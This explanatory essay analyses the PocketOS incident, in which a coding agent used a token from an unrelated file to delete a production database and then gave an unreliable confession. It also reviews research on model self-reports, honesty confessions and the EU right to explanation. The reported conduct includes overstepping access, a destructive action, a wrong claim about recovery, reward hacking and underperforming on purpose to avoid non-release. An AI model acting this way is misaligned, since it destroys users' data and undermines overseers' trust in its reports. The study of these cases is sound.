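### One command at PocketOS

Jer Crane founded PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent was doing a routine task for him in staging, a separate environment for testing changes. The agent ran in Cursor, an AI coding tool, and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

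The agent ran into a credential mismatch. It then found an access token in a file unrelated to its task and used it to send a single command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Simplified, the command was:

```
to:      Railway's API
token:   [found in an unrelated file]
action:  volumeDelete
target:  volume 3d2c42fb-...
```

An API lets programs send instructions to a service, and a volume is a unit of storage. This volume held the production database. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes.

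Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the command and the token. Crane wrote that users cannot limit what a token does. Abdelwahab disagrees and lists narrower kinds of token, but concedes that Railway's set-up process made it easy to create one with access to everything.

The two accounts also differ on the backups, largely because Crane was writing before the recovery. He believed the backups had been deleted along with the volume, since Railway's documentation warned of this. He restored a three-month-old copy and spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest.

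Railway could recover the data because it also kept disaster backups at another site. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and that the customer now has all its data back. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that a three-month gap remained, but this probably describes Crane's first restoration. Ground News' *'I Violated Every Principle I Was Given'*, a summary of press coverage, reports, as Railway does, that the missing months were recovered.

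### Sorting the confession

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The agent began its reply with a rule against guessing, written in capitals and with a swear word. It then admitted that it had "violated every principle I was given" and ended with a list of failings. Crane presented this as the agent "on the record, in writing", but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advised readers to be sceptical of the details because the chatbot had reported some of them itself.

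Some of the statements deserve more salt than others:

| Statement in the agent's reply | What could confirm it |
|---|---|
| Nobody had asked it to delete anything | The user's messages |
| It ran a destructive command | The action log |
| It didn't check whether the volume was shared between environments | The action log, if it contains no such check |
| It didn't read Railway's documentation first | The action log, if it never opened those pages |
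| It had a rule against guessing | The written instructions |
| It had a rule against destructive git commands that the user had not requested | The written instructions |
| It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | Nothing recorded |
| It deleted the volume to "fix" the credential mismatch | Nothing recorded |
| It didn't understand what it was doing | Nothing recorded |

The statements about actions are the strongest, but confirming them still requires a complete log, because two of them are about things the agent didn't do. Even a complete log could not rule out that Railway's documentation was in the model's training data.

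The rules are also easy to confirm. Crane writes that they are consistent with Cursor's published instructions and with his own for the project. But an accurate quotation shows only that the text was available when the agent wrote its reply, not that the agent considered the rule before it acted.

The agent also applied one of the rules loosely. The rule's examples are operations that can wipe out earlier work in git, a program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a volume through Railway's API is not a git operation. The agent acknowledged the difference by calling the deletion "far worse", which is fair, but it had broken the spirit of the rule and not its wording. "Every principle" is therefore an exaggeration, or at least impossible to confirm without checking all the agent's instructions. The reply also called deleting a volume the most irreversible action possible, but Railway then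 reversed the deletion. Like Replit's agent, this one made a confident claim about recovery that turned out to be wrong.

That leaves the agent's motive and understanding, which Crane had asked about. The most informative claim in the reply is that the agent guessed, since this would mean it mistook a production volume for a staging one. The claim is plausible, but the command contains only an identification number, which doesn't show what the agent took the volume to be. By the time the agent wrote the reply, the conversation included both the deletion and a rule against guessing. A model given that text could easily produce "I guessed" regardless of what had led to the command.

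Any reasoning that the agent wrote before the deletion would be better evidence, but Crane published only the command and the later reply.

Gizmodo called the reply "comprehensively self-flagellating". Developers can train a model to admit fault, so an apologetic tone doesn't show whether the details are right.

### Should anyone ask?

Benj Edwards (2025) argues in *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* that asking what went wrong, which is sensible with a colleague, doesn't work with a chatbot. The technology magazine Ars Technica published his article less than a month after the Replit incident.

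Edwards argues, in part, that a language model cannot replay the computation behind an earlier output. Its text generation also involves chance, so the same question about its abilities can get a different answer each time. He adds that the model is only one component of a product and may have no information about the others. This fits the Replit case well, because the rollback system was separate from the model whose output described it as useless.

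He also thinks the user's wording influences the reply. A worried question about whether everything is gone makes a pessimistic answer more likely, whatever the state of the database. Crane's question was less leading, since the agent really had deleted the volume, but "why did you do it?" still prompts the agent to give a motive.

One Useful Thing's *How to Get an AI to Lie to You* had made a similar point earlier and more strongly, claiming that asking an AI to explain itself always produces a lie. That is too strong for coding agents, which often have a transcript of the files they opened, the commands they ran and the results. An ordinary chatbot may have only its previous answer to consult. An agent can search a long session for the command that deleted the database, list the steps before it and pick out the instructions that applied, which is useful to someone who has just lost their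 data. The checkable half of the PocketOS reply is roughly this kind of summary, and Crane could compare it with the log line by line.

The agent has no special authority when it summarises its own transcript. It would be worth having another language model summarise the same transcript, so that a person can check the places where the two summaries disagree. "List every command you ran before the deletion, with its output" is a better request than "Why did you do that?", because the transcript contains the commands and their output. The provider's documentation is a better source than the agent on whether the data is recoverable.

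The summary can only be as good as the transcript. In long sessions, the software may replace earlier steps with a shortened version, leaving the agent with only that version to work from. Transcripts can also contain false entries. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that investigators found deliberately falsified entries in more than 7 per cent of the agent transcripts they examined.

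### What an action log omits

Even a complete and accurate log would not answer Crane's question. Abdelwahab explains that Railway's API treated the agent's request like one from an automated script. The token was valid, so the deletion went ahead. Railway's record would look the same if Crane had typed the command himself.

The agent's own log records more, including the search that turned up the token. It shows which call the agent made but not why. The agent may have mistaken the volume for a staging one, or never considered which environment it belonged to. It may have identified the volume correctly and treated the deletion as acceptable. Or it may have responded to an error message by trying to start again with an empty volume. These explanations could all lead to the same command, but they need different remedies. Clearer labels would help if the agent mistook the volume for a staging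 one, but not if it identified the volume correctly and thought deleting it was acceptable, which would be a problem with the model.

Crane presumably wanted to know why the agent deleted the volume rather than asking him for the right credential. Winikoff's coffee agent could answer contrastive questions like this from its goal-plan tree, but a coding agent has no list of the options it did not take. If it never wrote anything about asking Crane, the transcript contains no reason for rejecting that option.

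Abdelwahab infers the missing reason, writing that the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step" towards fixing something unrelated. He may well be right, but the request that reached Railway did not include the agent's reason for sending it. His inference has the same standing as the agent's own explanation, except that it comes from a person who had studied the incident.

Railway could prevent a repeat without knowing why the agent deleted the database. Its dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, and Railway extended the delay to the API. This works whether the agent was confused, careless or following a bad suggestion. Most of Crane's demands don't depend on the reason either. He wants services to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, and to limit what each token can do, because an agent can ignore instructions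 in a prompt. The reason matters more for predicting what the agent will do on a service where deletions can't be undone.

### METR's proposal for investigations

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, has proposed a way to look for such reasons without relying on the agent's own explanation. METR's *Updates* page lists the proposal, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, under 28 July 2026. The proposal followed OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. METR had already documented 44 incidents at several companies in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

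The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that AI companies log incidents systematically and that independent researchers lead the investigations of the most serious ones, or at least review them in depth. Investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning changed along the way and whether it tried to deceive anyone. They would also ask whether it would have gone further in other circumstances.

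Then they would look for the root cause. Perhaps particular training runs had rewarded similar behaviour, or it had appeared suddenly. They would also judge whether the company's planned fix addressed the cause or only this one result.

These investigations need far more than a log, and METR wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, it suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and retrain the model to see how its behaviour changes. This is similar to deleting a causal link from XPLAIN's domain model and rerunning the Writer, but retraining a large model costs vastly more.

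Rerunning the model would have helped Crane most. Suppose investigators rebuilt his staging environment, gave the same agent the same credential mismatch and ran it 100 times. If it deleted the volume in 30 runs, but in only 2 of another 100 runs with the volume clearly labelled "production", mistaken identity would look like a major cause. That would be much better evidence than the agent's answer, "I guessed". But it would still describe only a tendency, and could not establish what caused the one command on 24 April.

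Outsiders are starting to get some of the access METR wants. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic has opened its internal systems to METR researchers for safety reviews. But a full investigation could take weeks or months, and METR intends it for the worst incidents. METR also suggests narrower first investigations to establish the basic facts sooner, which seems more realistic for a small company whose database was deleted. Crane did not get even a narrow investigation at first, and neither Anthropic nor Cursor had commented publicly when The Deep Dive reported on the case.

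## Language models trained to report on themselves

Nobody could check the PocketOS agent's claim that it had guessed, because there was no measurement to compare it with. Researchers can answer some simpler questions about a language model by measurement, such as whether its answer changes when they delete a sentence from the prompt. Several groups have trained models on such results. They ask a model what an experiment on it would show, compare its reply with the real result, and adjust the model so that the two match more often.

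A model trained on measurements learns from facts about itself, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the one came from explanations that people had written. The trained model still doesn't run the experiment or look up a result when a user asks a question, so the reason to believe its answer is that it has answered similar questions correctly in tests.

### Predicting the result of an experiment

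Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tuned several open-weight models, meaning that they gave finished models some further training. The models learned to answer three kinds of question:

| Question | Where the correct answer came from | Example of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does this feature (a pattern in the activations) respond to? | A public database of descriptions, which a language model had written after reading texts in which the feature was active | City names |
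| What would a different activation at this point do to the output? | The researchers copied in an activation from another prompt, such as one about Rome instead of Paris, and ran the model again | The output changes from "France" to "Italy" |
| How would the answer change without this part of the prompt? | The researchers removed that part and ran the model again | The answer changes from B to C |

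The third kind builds on the hint tests that Chen and colleagues used to study chains of thought. Suppose the model Qwen3-8B gets a multiple-choice exam question followed by the line "Hint: The answer is B", and picks B. The researchers delete the hint and ask again, and the model picks C. They then make a training example that shows the question with the hint and asks how the answer would change without the hint. The correct reply is that it would change to C. If the model picks B both times, the correct reply is that the answer would stay the same. The researchers kept the two outcomes roughly equal, so a model could not do well by always giving the same reply.

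Before this training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change in only 8.6 per cent of cases. Afterwards, it answered 83.4 per cent of new questions exactly right, including the letter it would have chosen. The paper reports a score of 8.9 per cent for the untrained model, which seems too low, because a model that nearly always predicts no change should be right about half the time. The comparison between two trained models is more informative.

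For that comparison, the researchers trained a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same facts about Qwen3-8B, and then swapped the roles:

| Replies that were exactly right | Removing a hint | Changing an activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B explaining itself | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B explaining Qwen3-8B | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B explaining itself | 63.8% | 48.6% |
| Qwen3-8B explaining Llama-3.1-8B | 56.7% | 41.7% |

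Each model explained itself better than the other model explained it, by 7 to 25 percentage points. Li and colleagues attribute this to privileged access, meaning a model can use information about its own workings more effectively than other models can.

Some of their other results make the advantage look less special. In the activation experiments, the explaining model received the new activation along with the text, but withholding the activation lowered Qwen3-8B's score only from 64.0 to 59.9 per cent. Most of its success therefore came from the text and from patterns it had learned in training. Closely related models also described a model's features as well as the model itself did. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own features, while the slightly older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 on the same ones and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. Performance seems to depend on how similar the two models'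 activations are.

The clearest practical benefit is that a model needs fewer examples to learn about itself than another model needs to learn about it. With 0.8 per cent of the training data on features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71 to 89 per cent of its final scores, depending on the measure, while Qwen3-8B reached 24 to 66 per cent of its own final scores, which were lower.

A model trained on measurements also learns any errors in them. The researchers checked 100 feature descriptions that had scored zero and found that only about 28 were clear mistakes by the trained model. In more than 40 cases, the supposedly correct description was poor. For example, one feature responded to phrases such as "rather than". The trained model described it as comparisons or contrasts, but its description in the database was technical terms about computation.

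The researchers kept the original model fixed and trained a copy to describe it, so the copy describes the model as it was before the training, not itself. They consider this more useful than strict self-description, and advise checking the answers against real experiments when the stakes are high.

### Stating the weights behind a choice

Many decisions depend on several factors, some of which count more than others. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested in *Self-Interpretability* whether a model can state how much each factor counts in its own decisions.

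They assigned 100 characters one kind of decision each. Macbeth, for instance, was always choosing between two condos, which differed in five attributes such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute. The character then chose the option with the higher score:

```
score = w1*a1 + w2*a2 + w3*a3 + w4*a4 + w5*a5

w = weight of an attribute
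a = the option's value for it, on a common scale
```

If the weight for ceiling height was −60, Macbeth preferred low ceilings. Common sense would not help a model guess this, because the weights were as likely to favour small condos with low ceilings as large ones with high ceilings.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without ever showing them the weights. They then had the models choose between new pairs of options and worked out from those choices which weights the models were actually using. In separate conversations, where the models could not look back at their choices, they asked for the weights directly. Finally, they trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half:

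| Correlation between stated and actual weights (1 is perfect, 0 is none) | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without training on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The models also became better at reporting preferences that the researchers had not instilled. For 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean, the models had to rely on their existing ideas about what each character would want. Training on reports raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The best result the researchers know of for people describing their own choices is about 0.80.

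Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Training a model to choose low ceilings may also have taught it to describe itself as liking them, in which case it is repeating a stored fact. That would be good enough for many purposes, but the weights it reports are stable tendencies, and Crane asked about one deletion. If the model had correctly reported giving more weight to speed than to caution, Crane would have learned something useful about the next task, but not why it sent that command.

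Without such training, models do much worse at describing their tendencies. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models an abstract description of a situation and asked how they would behave. Their answers barely correlated with what they did (0.04), and the models understated their harmful behaviour. A control that asked about a generic AI assistant gave a slightly higher correlation (0.16). The paper suggests that the little the models got right was about AI assistants in general.

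### Asking a second model to read the activations

Another approach uses a separate model to explain a model's behaviour. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language.

To use an oracle, researchers run the model they are studying, the target, on a prompt and copy its activations from a middle layer. They then write a question for the oracle, preceded by one placeholder character for each copied activation. As the oracle processes the placeholders, software scales the copied activations to the same size as the oracle's own and adds them together. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of either the target or the model the target was made from, so the oracle and the target represent things in similar ways.

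The oracles learned from about a million examples of three types. They answered questions about hidden instructions a model had received, answered yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicted the words just before or after the activations they were given. The researchers then tested the oracles on models with secrets, although none of the training examples came from such a model.

One test used 20 models that other researchers had trained to play a version of the game Taboo. Each model gave hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never wrote it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading activations. In another test, models secretly followed an encoded instruction, and the oracle identified it 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent. On three of four such tasks, the oracles matched or beat the best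 alternative of any kind.

These are good results for research tools, but an oracle that names the wrong word four times out of five is unreliable. It also gives no sign of which answers to trust. Karvonen and colleagues report that oracles often answer even when their confidence is low, because nobody trained them to express uncertainty. An oracle doesn't show how it reached an answer either, whereas Lindsey and colleagues could test their account of addition by changing individual features.

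An oracle can also be right for the wrong reason. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that it may reconstruct the target's text from the activations and answer from that, as any reader of the transcript could. The Taboo test guards against this because the secret word isn't in the text. But an oracle asked why an agent deleted a volume could reconstruct the session and guess from it, and that guess would be no better than Abdelwahab's.

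### A separate report, rewarded only for honesty

The methods described so far need a measured answer to train on. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that doesn't, but it addresses the narrower question of whether a model followed its instructions.

After the model has answered a user, a further message asks it for a "confession". This is a report in three parts:

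- a list of the instructions and aims, stated or implied, that the answer should have met
- an analysis of whether the answer met each one
- any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls

The training is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a scoring model rewards some outputs more than others. The reward for the main answer covers qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, style and safety. The reward for the confession covers only its honesty, and neither reward affects the other. A model that cheats on a task and admits it therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for the admission.

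In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model can't count reliably, so it writes "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its length. In its confession, the model lists the word counts as a requirement, marks that requirement as not met and notes that the first sentence doesn't seem to have 12 words.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. As worded, that is a share of all answers, not just those in which the model misbehaved. With the same figure, a model that misbehaved in 20 per cent of its answers would have failed to confess in 22 per cent of those.

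Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a model that learns to cheat on a task will still tend to confess honestly, because honesty is usually the easier way to earn the reward for the confession. Suppose that on a hard programming task the model has a 10 per cent chance of finding a real solution and a 50 per cent chance of fooling the scoring model. Training will then favour fooling it. If a false confession would also succeed half the time, an honest one earns more reward on average as long as the scoring model accepts it more than half the time. The scoring model probably will, because an honest confession can point to the exact place where the model cheated.

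An experiment with a deliberately weak scoring model supports this. As training went on, the model being trained got better at fooling the scorer with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and eventually it confessed in nearly 100 per cent of cases where it had failed. The argument is weaker when the model reports that nothing went wrong, because checking that report can be as hard as checking the answer itself, which was the original problem.

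OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not detected its mistake. Replit's agent may have been similarly confused when it wrote that a rollback was impossible. If so, a confession would have repeated the error.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to state outright that it had failed a requirement, and less likely to write that it was unsure. One test apparently had the opposite result. In it, the model learned that its developers would not release it if it scored above 50 per cent, and it sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. In most of the missed cases, the confession admitted the wrong answers but did not explicitly say that the model gave them to stay under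 the limit.

They also tried using confessions to detect whether a hint or a bias had influenced an answer. In many cases, a monitor that read the chain of thought did better than one that read the confession, although also giving it the confession sometimes helped. This is unsurprising because the training rewarded reports about broken instructions, and a hint can change an answer without breaking any. Barak and colleagues add that a model might confess honestly to everything it was asked about and still omit a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

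Models that readily confess can also make false admissions. *Did you lie?* (2026) questioned ordinary models about bad habits, such as inventing citations, that other researchers had trained into different models. Llama-3.3-70B had no such training, but it admitted to four of these habits in 17.5 to 20 per cent of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so in 0 to 2.5 per cent. None of the three had OpenAI's confession training, so the result is weak evidence about that method, but it is a good reason to check an admission like the PocketOS agent's against the log.

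*Split Personality Training* (2026) raises the separate concern that confession training could in theory make the main answers worse, because it adjusts the same internal numbers that produce them. Its method puts the honest reporter in a small add-on that stays switched off while the model works, so training the reporter can't alter the model's normal behaviour.

### Is this introspection, and does it matter?

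Researchers disagree about what a correct self-report shows. Models explain their own activations better than other models can, but *Can LLMs Introspect?* disputes the conclusion that Li, Karvonen and their colleagues draw from this. The paper argues that a model's activations are already in the form its own layers process, while a different model must first learn to translate them. The advantage therefore follows from the architecture and requires no special ability to monitor oneself. The results for closely related models fit this explanation well, because Llama-3-8B needs almost no translation to read Llama-3.1-8B's activations.

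The paper sets a higher standard for introspection. The model must use information that the input doesn't contain, and must also represent its internal states as its own. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number gets too large could be right every time without monitoring itself in this sense.

The paper's own experiments are on other methods, including the tests with inserted concepts. It adds a condition that leaves the activations unchanged and uses the prompt to tell the model that it is obsessed with a topic such as poetry. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported this as an inserted thought too. They could not reliably distinguish a prompted obsession from an inserted concept, even when the question offered both as options. They seem to detect that something is odd, but not what happened inside them.

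The objection concerns how the model gets its answer, so a user who only wants a true answer can set most of it aside. Qwen3-8B's replies about hints matched the experiment 83.4 per cent of the time, and they would be no more accurate if the model had introspected in the strictest sense.

How a model arrives at an answer about itself affects when the user can rely on that answer. *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that fine-tuning may install a mechanism for one task without creating a general capacity. A model that has learned to predict the effect of hints in exam questions might give unreliable answers about a credential in a coding session, and those answers would sound just as confident. Its accuracy has to be tested on each new kind of question.

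A user who wants to know whether a hint mattered may also be able to delete it and run the model again. This takes about as much time and compute as asking the model, and it shows the actual result. Asking makes more sense when the experiment would take a lot of time or compute, or when a prompt has thousands of lines and the user doesn't know which ones to delete.

### Training descriptions and behaviour to agree

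Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose making this kind of training much more general. Three of them also worked on the study of hints and activations. Standard training scores each answer separately, so a model can give a reasonable description of itself in one conversation and contradict it in the next without losing any reward. They want training to score related answers together:

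```
total = usual training score + k * consistency

consistency =  0  if the answers fit together
              -1  if they conflict
k           =  how much consistency counts
```

Suppose a model says it would refuse one request but not another. The trainers give it both requests, and it refuses both. Its description does not match its behaviour, so it loses points. Trainers could use the same scheme to score a model's account of which of its layers retrieves a fact, or a claim in its chain of thought that one detail decided its answer. To check that claim, they would change the detail and see whether the answer changed.

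Pres and colleagues support both ways of removing a conflict between a model's description of itself and its behaviour. Training can correct the description, or it can change the behaviour to fit. Changing the behaviour might be a good way to make a model behave as well as it claims to, but it makes the description true only from then on. If Cursor's agent had described itself as always asking before deleting anything, training it to do so would have protected the next customer, but it would not have explained to Crane what the agent had already done.

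The paper is a proposal and reports no new experiment. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model could avoid contradictions by becoming so cautious that its answers are useless. A vague description such as "I try to be careful" would also pass almost any test. They suggest also rewarding answers for being helpful and specific. A model can be consistently wrong, and they cite work in which consistency training made models more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear.

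### Learning to answer "I don't know why"

None of the methods described here trains a model to reply that it doesn't know why it did something. In Li's experiments on hints, the model could reply only that its answer would change or stay the same. Plunkett's models had to give a number for every attribute. The activation oracles weren't trained to express doubt, and often guessed.

Confessions come closest to reporting the limits of a model's self-knowledge, because the scoring model rewards a full list of uncertainties. But these uncertainties are about producing the answer, such as how to read an ambiguous instruction. A model can report that "short" was ambiguous and still invent a reason for what it wrote. After training, the model gave fewer "unsure" replies in cases where it had misbehaved. That was an improvement, but it is no evidence that the model had learned the limits of its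 self-knowledge.

Pres and colleagues discuss training models to state how likely they are to answer a question correctly. Trainers run the model on the question many times and compare its stated confidence with how often it answers correctly. This tests whether the model can judge its accuracy, but a model can be rightly confident that 36 plus 59 is 95 without knowing how it did the addition.

The same idea could work for explanations wherever an experiment supplies the correct one. Li's training could allow a third reply, "I can't tell", and score the replies like this:

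| Reply | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct prediction | +1 |
| "I can't tell" | 0 |
| Wrong prediction | −2 |

If the model has a probability p of being right, a prediction scores p − 2(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when p is more than two thirds. Below that, admitting ignorance scores higher. Researchers could then check whether the model declined the questions it would have got wrong. It would be harder to find out whether the habit carried over to a question like Crane's, where no experiment has established the right answer.

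## The Dun &amp; Bradstreet Austria ruling: what a person refused a contract must be told

A company that uses an algorithm to reject a customer cannot always decline to explain the decision. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Lawyers argued for years over whether that amounts to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, answered the question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

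### A refusal over ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which rated her as not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic behind the assessment. D&B went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that it had already told her enough. It had given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough. D&B should have explained how it reached the score, or at least why it could not do so.

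D&B then provided nothing more. CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the judgment, but the city considered that D&B had done its duty. She took the city to the Vienna Administrative Court, which had to work out exactly what D&B should hand over and appointed an expert to help. The expert's minimum was:

- the personal data that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
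- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as a range of ages

So that CK could check all this, the expert also wanted D&B to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Vienna court had noticed that D&B told CK her credit standing was very good, even though the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. D&B seemed to have explained a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal.

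In February 2022 the Vienna court referred six questions to the CJEU. It asked how much detail "meaningful" information must contain and whether the person must be able to check that the information is true. It also asked what should happen when a full answer would reveal trade secrets or other people's data.

In an earlier, related case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the CJEU held in December 2023 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score when deciding about a contract. A scoring company such as D&B can therefore owe the customer an explanation even though the operator sent the refusal.

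### What "meaningful" requires

The GDPR's word for "meaningful" has different senses in different languages. The Dutch and Portuguese words suggest useful information, the Romanian word suggests relevant information, and the English and German words can mean either intelligible or valuable. The CJEU decided that these meanings complement one another. It also reasoned that people have the right to give their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can hardly do without understanding the reasons for it. The Court concluded that they have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result.

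The company must explain, concisely and in plain language, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. The company must provide this explanation even if its system is complex.

The Court also held that a company does not meet its duty merely by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the process, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. An accurate execution trace is therefore not sufficient, so Hilton's objection to reading out a whole trace now has something like the force of a legal rule.

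For credit profiles, the Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, like the minimal-change explanation of Alex's credit score. Because the Court wrote "could", national courts may accept this form of explanation but do not have to require it.

Before the CJEU ruled, it received an opinion from an Advocate General, who advises the judges independently. The opinion cites some of the academic debate, including a 2017 article by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi whose title states that the GDPR contains no right to explanation. They had pointed out that the phrase about explaining a decision appears only in the regulation's preamble, which is not binding by itself. The judges used the preamble to interpret the binding article. Wachter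 and Mittelstadt also co-wrote the 2017 paper that proposed counterfactual explanations, which are one way to satisfy the right they had said the GDPR lacks.

### One refusal explained three ways

Suppose that a scoring company assesses Anna, who is 30, has moved three times in five years and lives in a postcode where 6 per cent of bills go unpaid. An invented formula estimates the risk that she will miss payments:

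```
z    = -2.0 - 0.03*age + 0.6*moves + 0.1*unpaid
risk = 1 / (1 + e^-z)

refuse if risk is above 0.20
```

For Anna, z is −0.5 and the risk is 0.38, so the phone company refuses her. She can recalculate the result from the formula if she knows her own values and remembers some school algebra. The formula would not help many customers, though, and real scoring formulas are usually longer.

The company could instead send her the steps:

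```
09:14:02  match name, birth date, address: 1 record
09:14:02  addresses in past 5 years: 4, so moves = 3
09:14:03  postcode table, version 12: unpaid = 6
09:14:03  z = -0.5, risk = 0.378
09:14:03  0.378 is above 0.20: send "refuse"
```

Unlike the formula, this list shows where the number of moves came from. But Anna still cannot tell whether three moves is a lot, or whether her age helped or hurt her.

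An explanation closer to what the Court describes might read:

> We estimated a 38 per cent risk that you would miss payments. The phone company refuses anyone above 20 per cent. We used your age, your three moves in the past five years and the share of unpaid bills in your postcode. Your moves raised the estimate most. If you had moved only once, the estimate would have been 15 per cent, and the company would have accepted you.

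Anna can use this information. For example, if two of the moves were into a temporary flat and back while builders repaired her home, she can argue that those moves have no bearing on whether she pays her bills.

The company still has some choice about which counterfactual to give. With no unpaid bills in her postcode, Anna's estimate would have fallen only to 25 per cent, so she would still have been refused. If she had been 60, it would have been just under 20 per cent. A letter that mentioned only the moves would be true, but it would leave out that a 60-year-old with the same history could have had the contract, which Anna might consider the best reason to object.

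A single counterfactual is therefore probably not enough, because the person must also understand which data the company used. The Advocate General thought the explanation should also describe the method, the criteria and the weight of each criterion. The judges did not repeat the requirement about weights, so it is unclear whether Anna's letter would have to include them or whether "your moves raised the estimate most" would be enough.

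### When the company claims a trade secret

D&B's main defence was that its method was secret. Austrian law supported this defence, because it generally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a company's trade secrets. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the interests have to be balanced case by case and a country cannot fix the result in advance.

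A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or personal data about others, must now give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The company's interest in secrecy can limit the answer, but it should not be a reason to refuse all information.

The Advocate General expected few conflicts because people have no right to the algorithm itself. Anna's letter alone reveals little, but the formula behind it has only four fixed numbers, and a competitor who collected exact estimates for four sufficiently different customers could calculate all of them. Most real models would be harder to reconstruct, but a company might still reasonably prefer to give rounded figures.

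### Who checks that the explanation is true

The Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to check whether the decision was really based on what D&B told her. The CJEU's Advocate General thought she must, and wanted people to be able to verify a "causal link" between the method and criteria described to them and the result.

The judges answered this question together with two others. The explanation must by law describe the procedure that the company actually applied, but the judgment does not include the requirement that the person be able to find out whether the explanation does so.

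To address the contradiction in CK's case, the CJEU said she can demand any separate profile that D&B prepared for the operator and never showed her, because it is her personal data. D&B must also explain any difference between that profile and the "equal weighting" result.

CK had an unusual clue, because a very good score obviously did not fit with a refusal. Anna would have no such clue, since a letter that gave her moves as the reason would look just as convincing if the company had really rejected her because of her postcode. She could expose the error by running the system again with one move instead of three, but she has no access to it.

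A data protection authority could run that test, since the GDPR empowers it to obtain any information it needs from a company, but the judgment doesn't require authorities to routinely compare explanations with the systems they describe. A court or authority would normally check only after a complaint, or when a company claims secrecy. CK could have used the expert's list of other scores to do a rough check herself, but the judgment leaves access to other people's data to the court or authority.

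The judgment also doesn't specify which company should explain what would have changed the decision. Anna's letter includes the phone company's 20 per cent limit, but a scoring company may not know its client's limit. In that case, it can explain only what would have changed the score.

### How authorities and courts have used the ruling

Within two weeks of the judgment, the Austrian data protection authority alerted the financial services trade body to it and to the right of access in credit scoring, in a letter of 11 March 2025 (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025).

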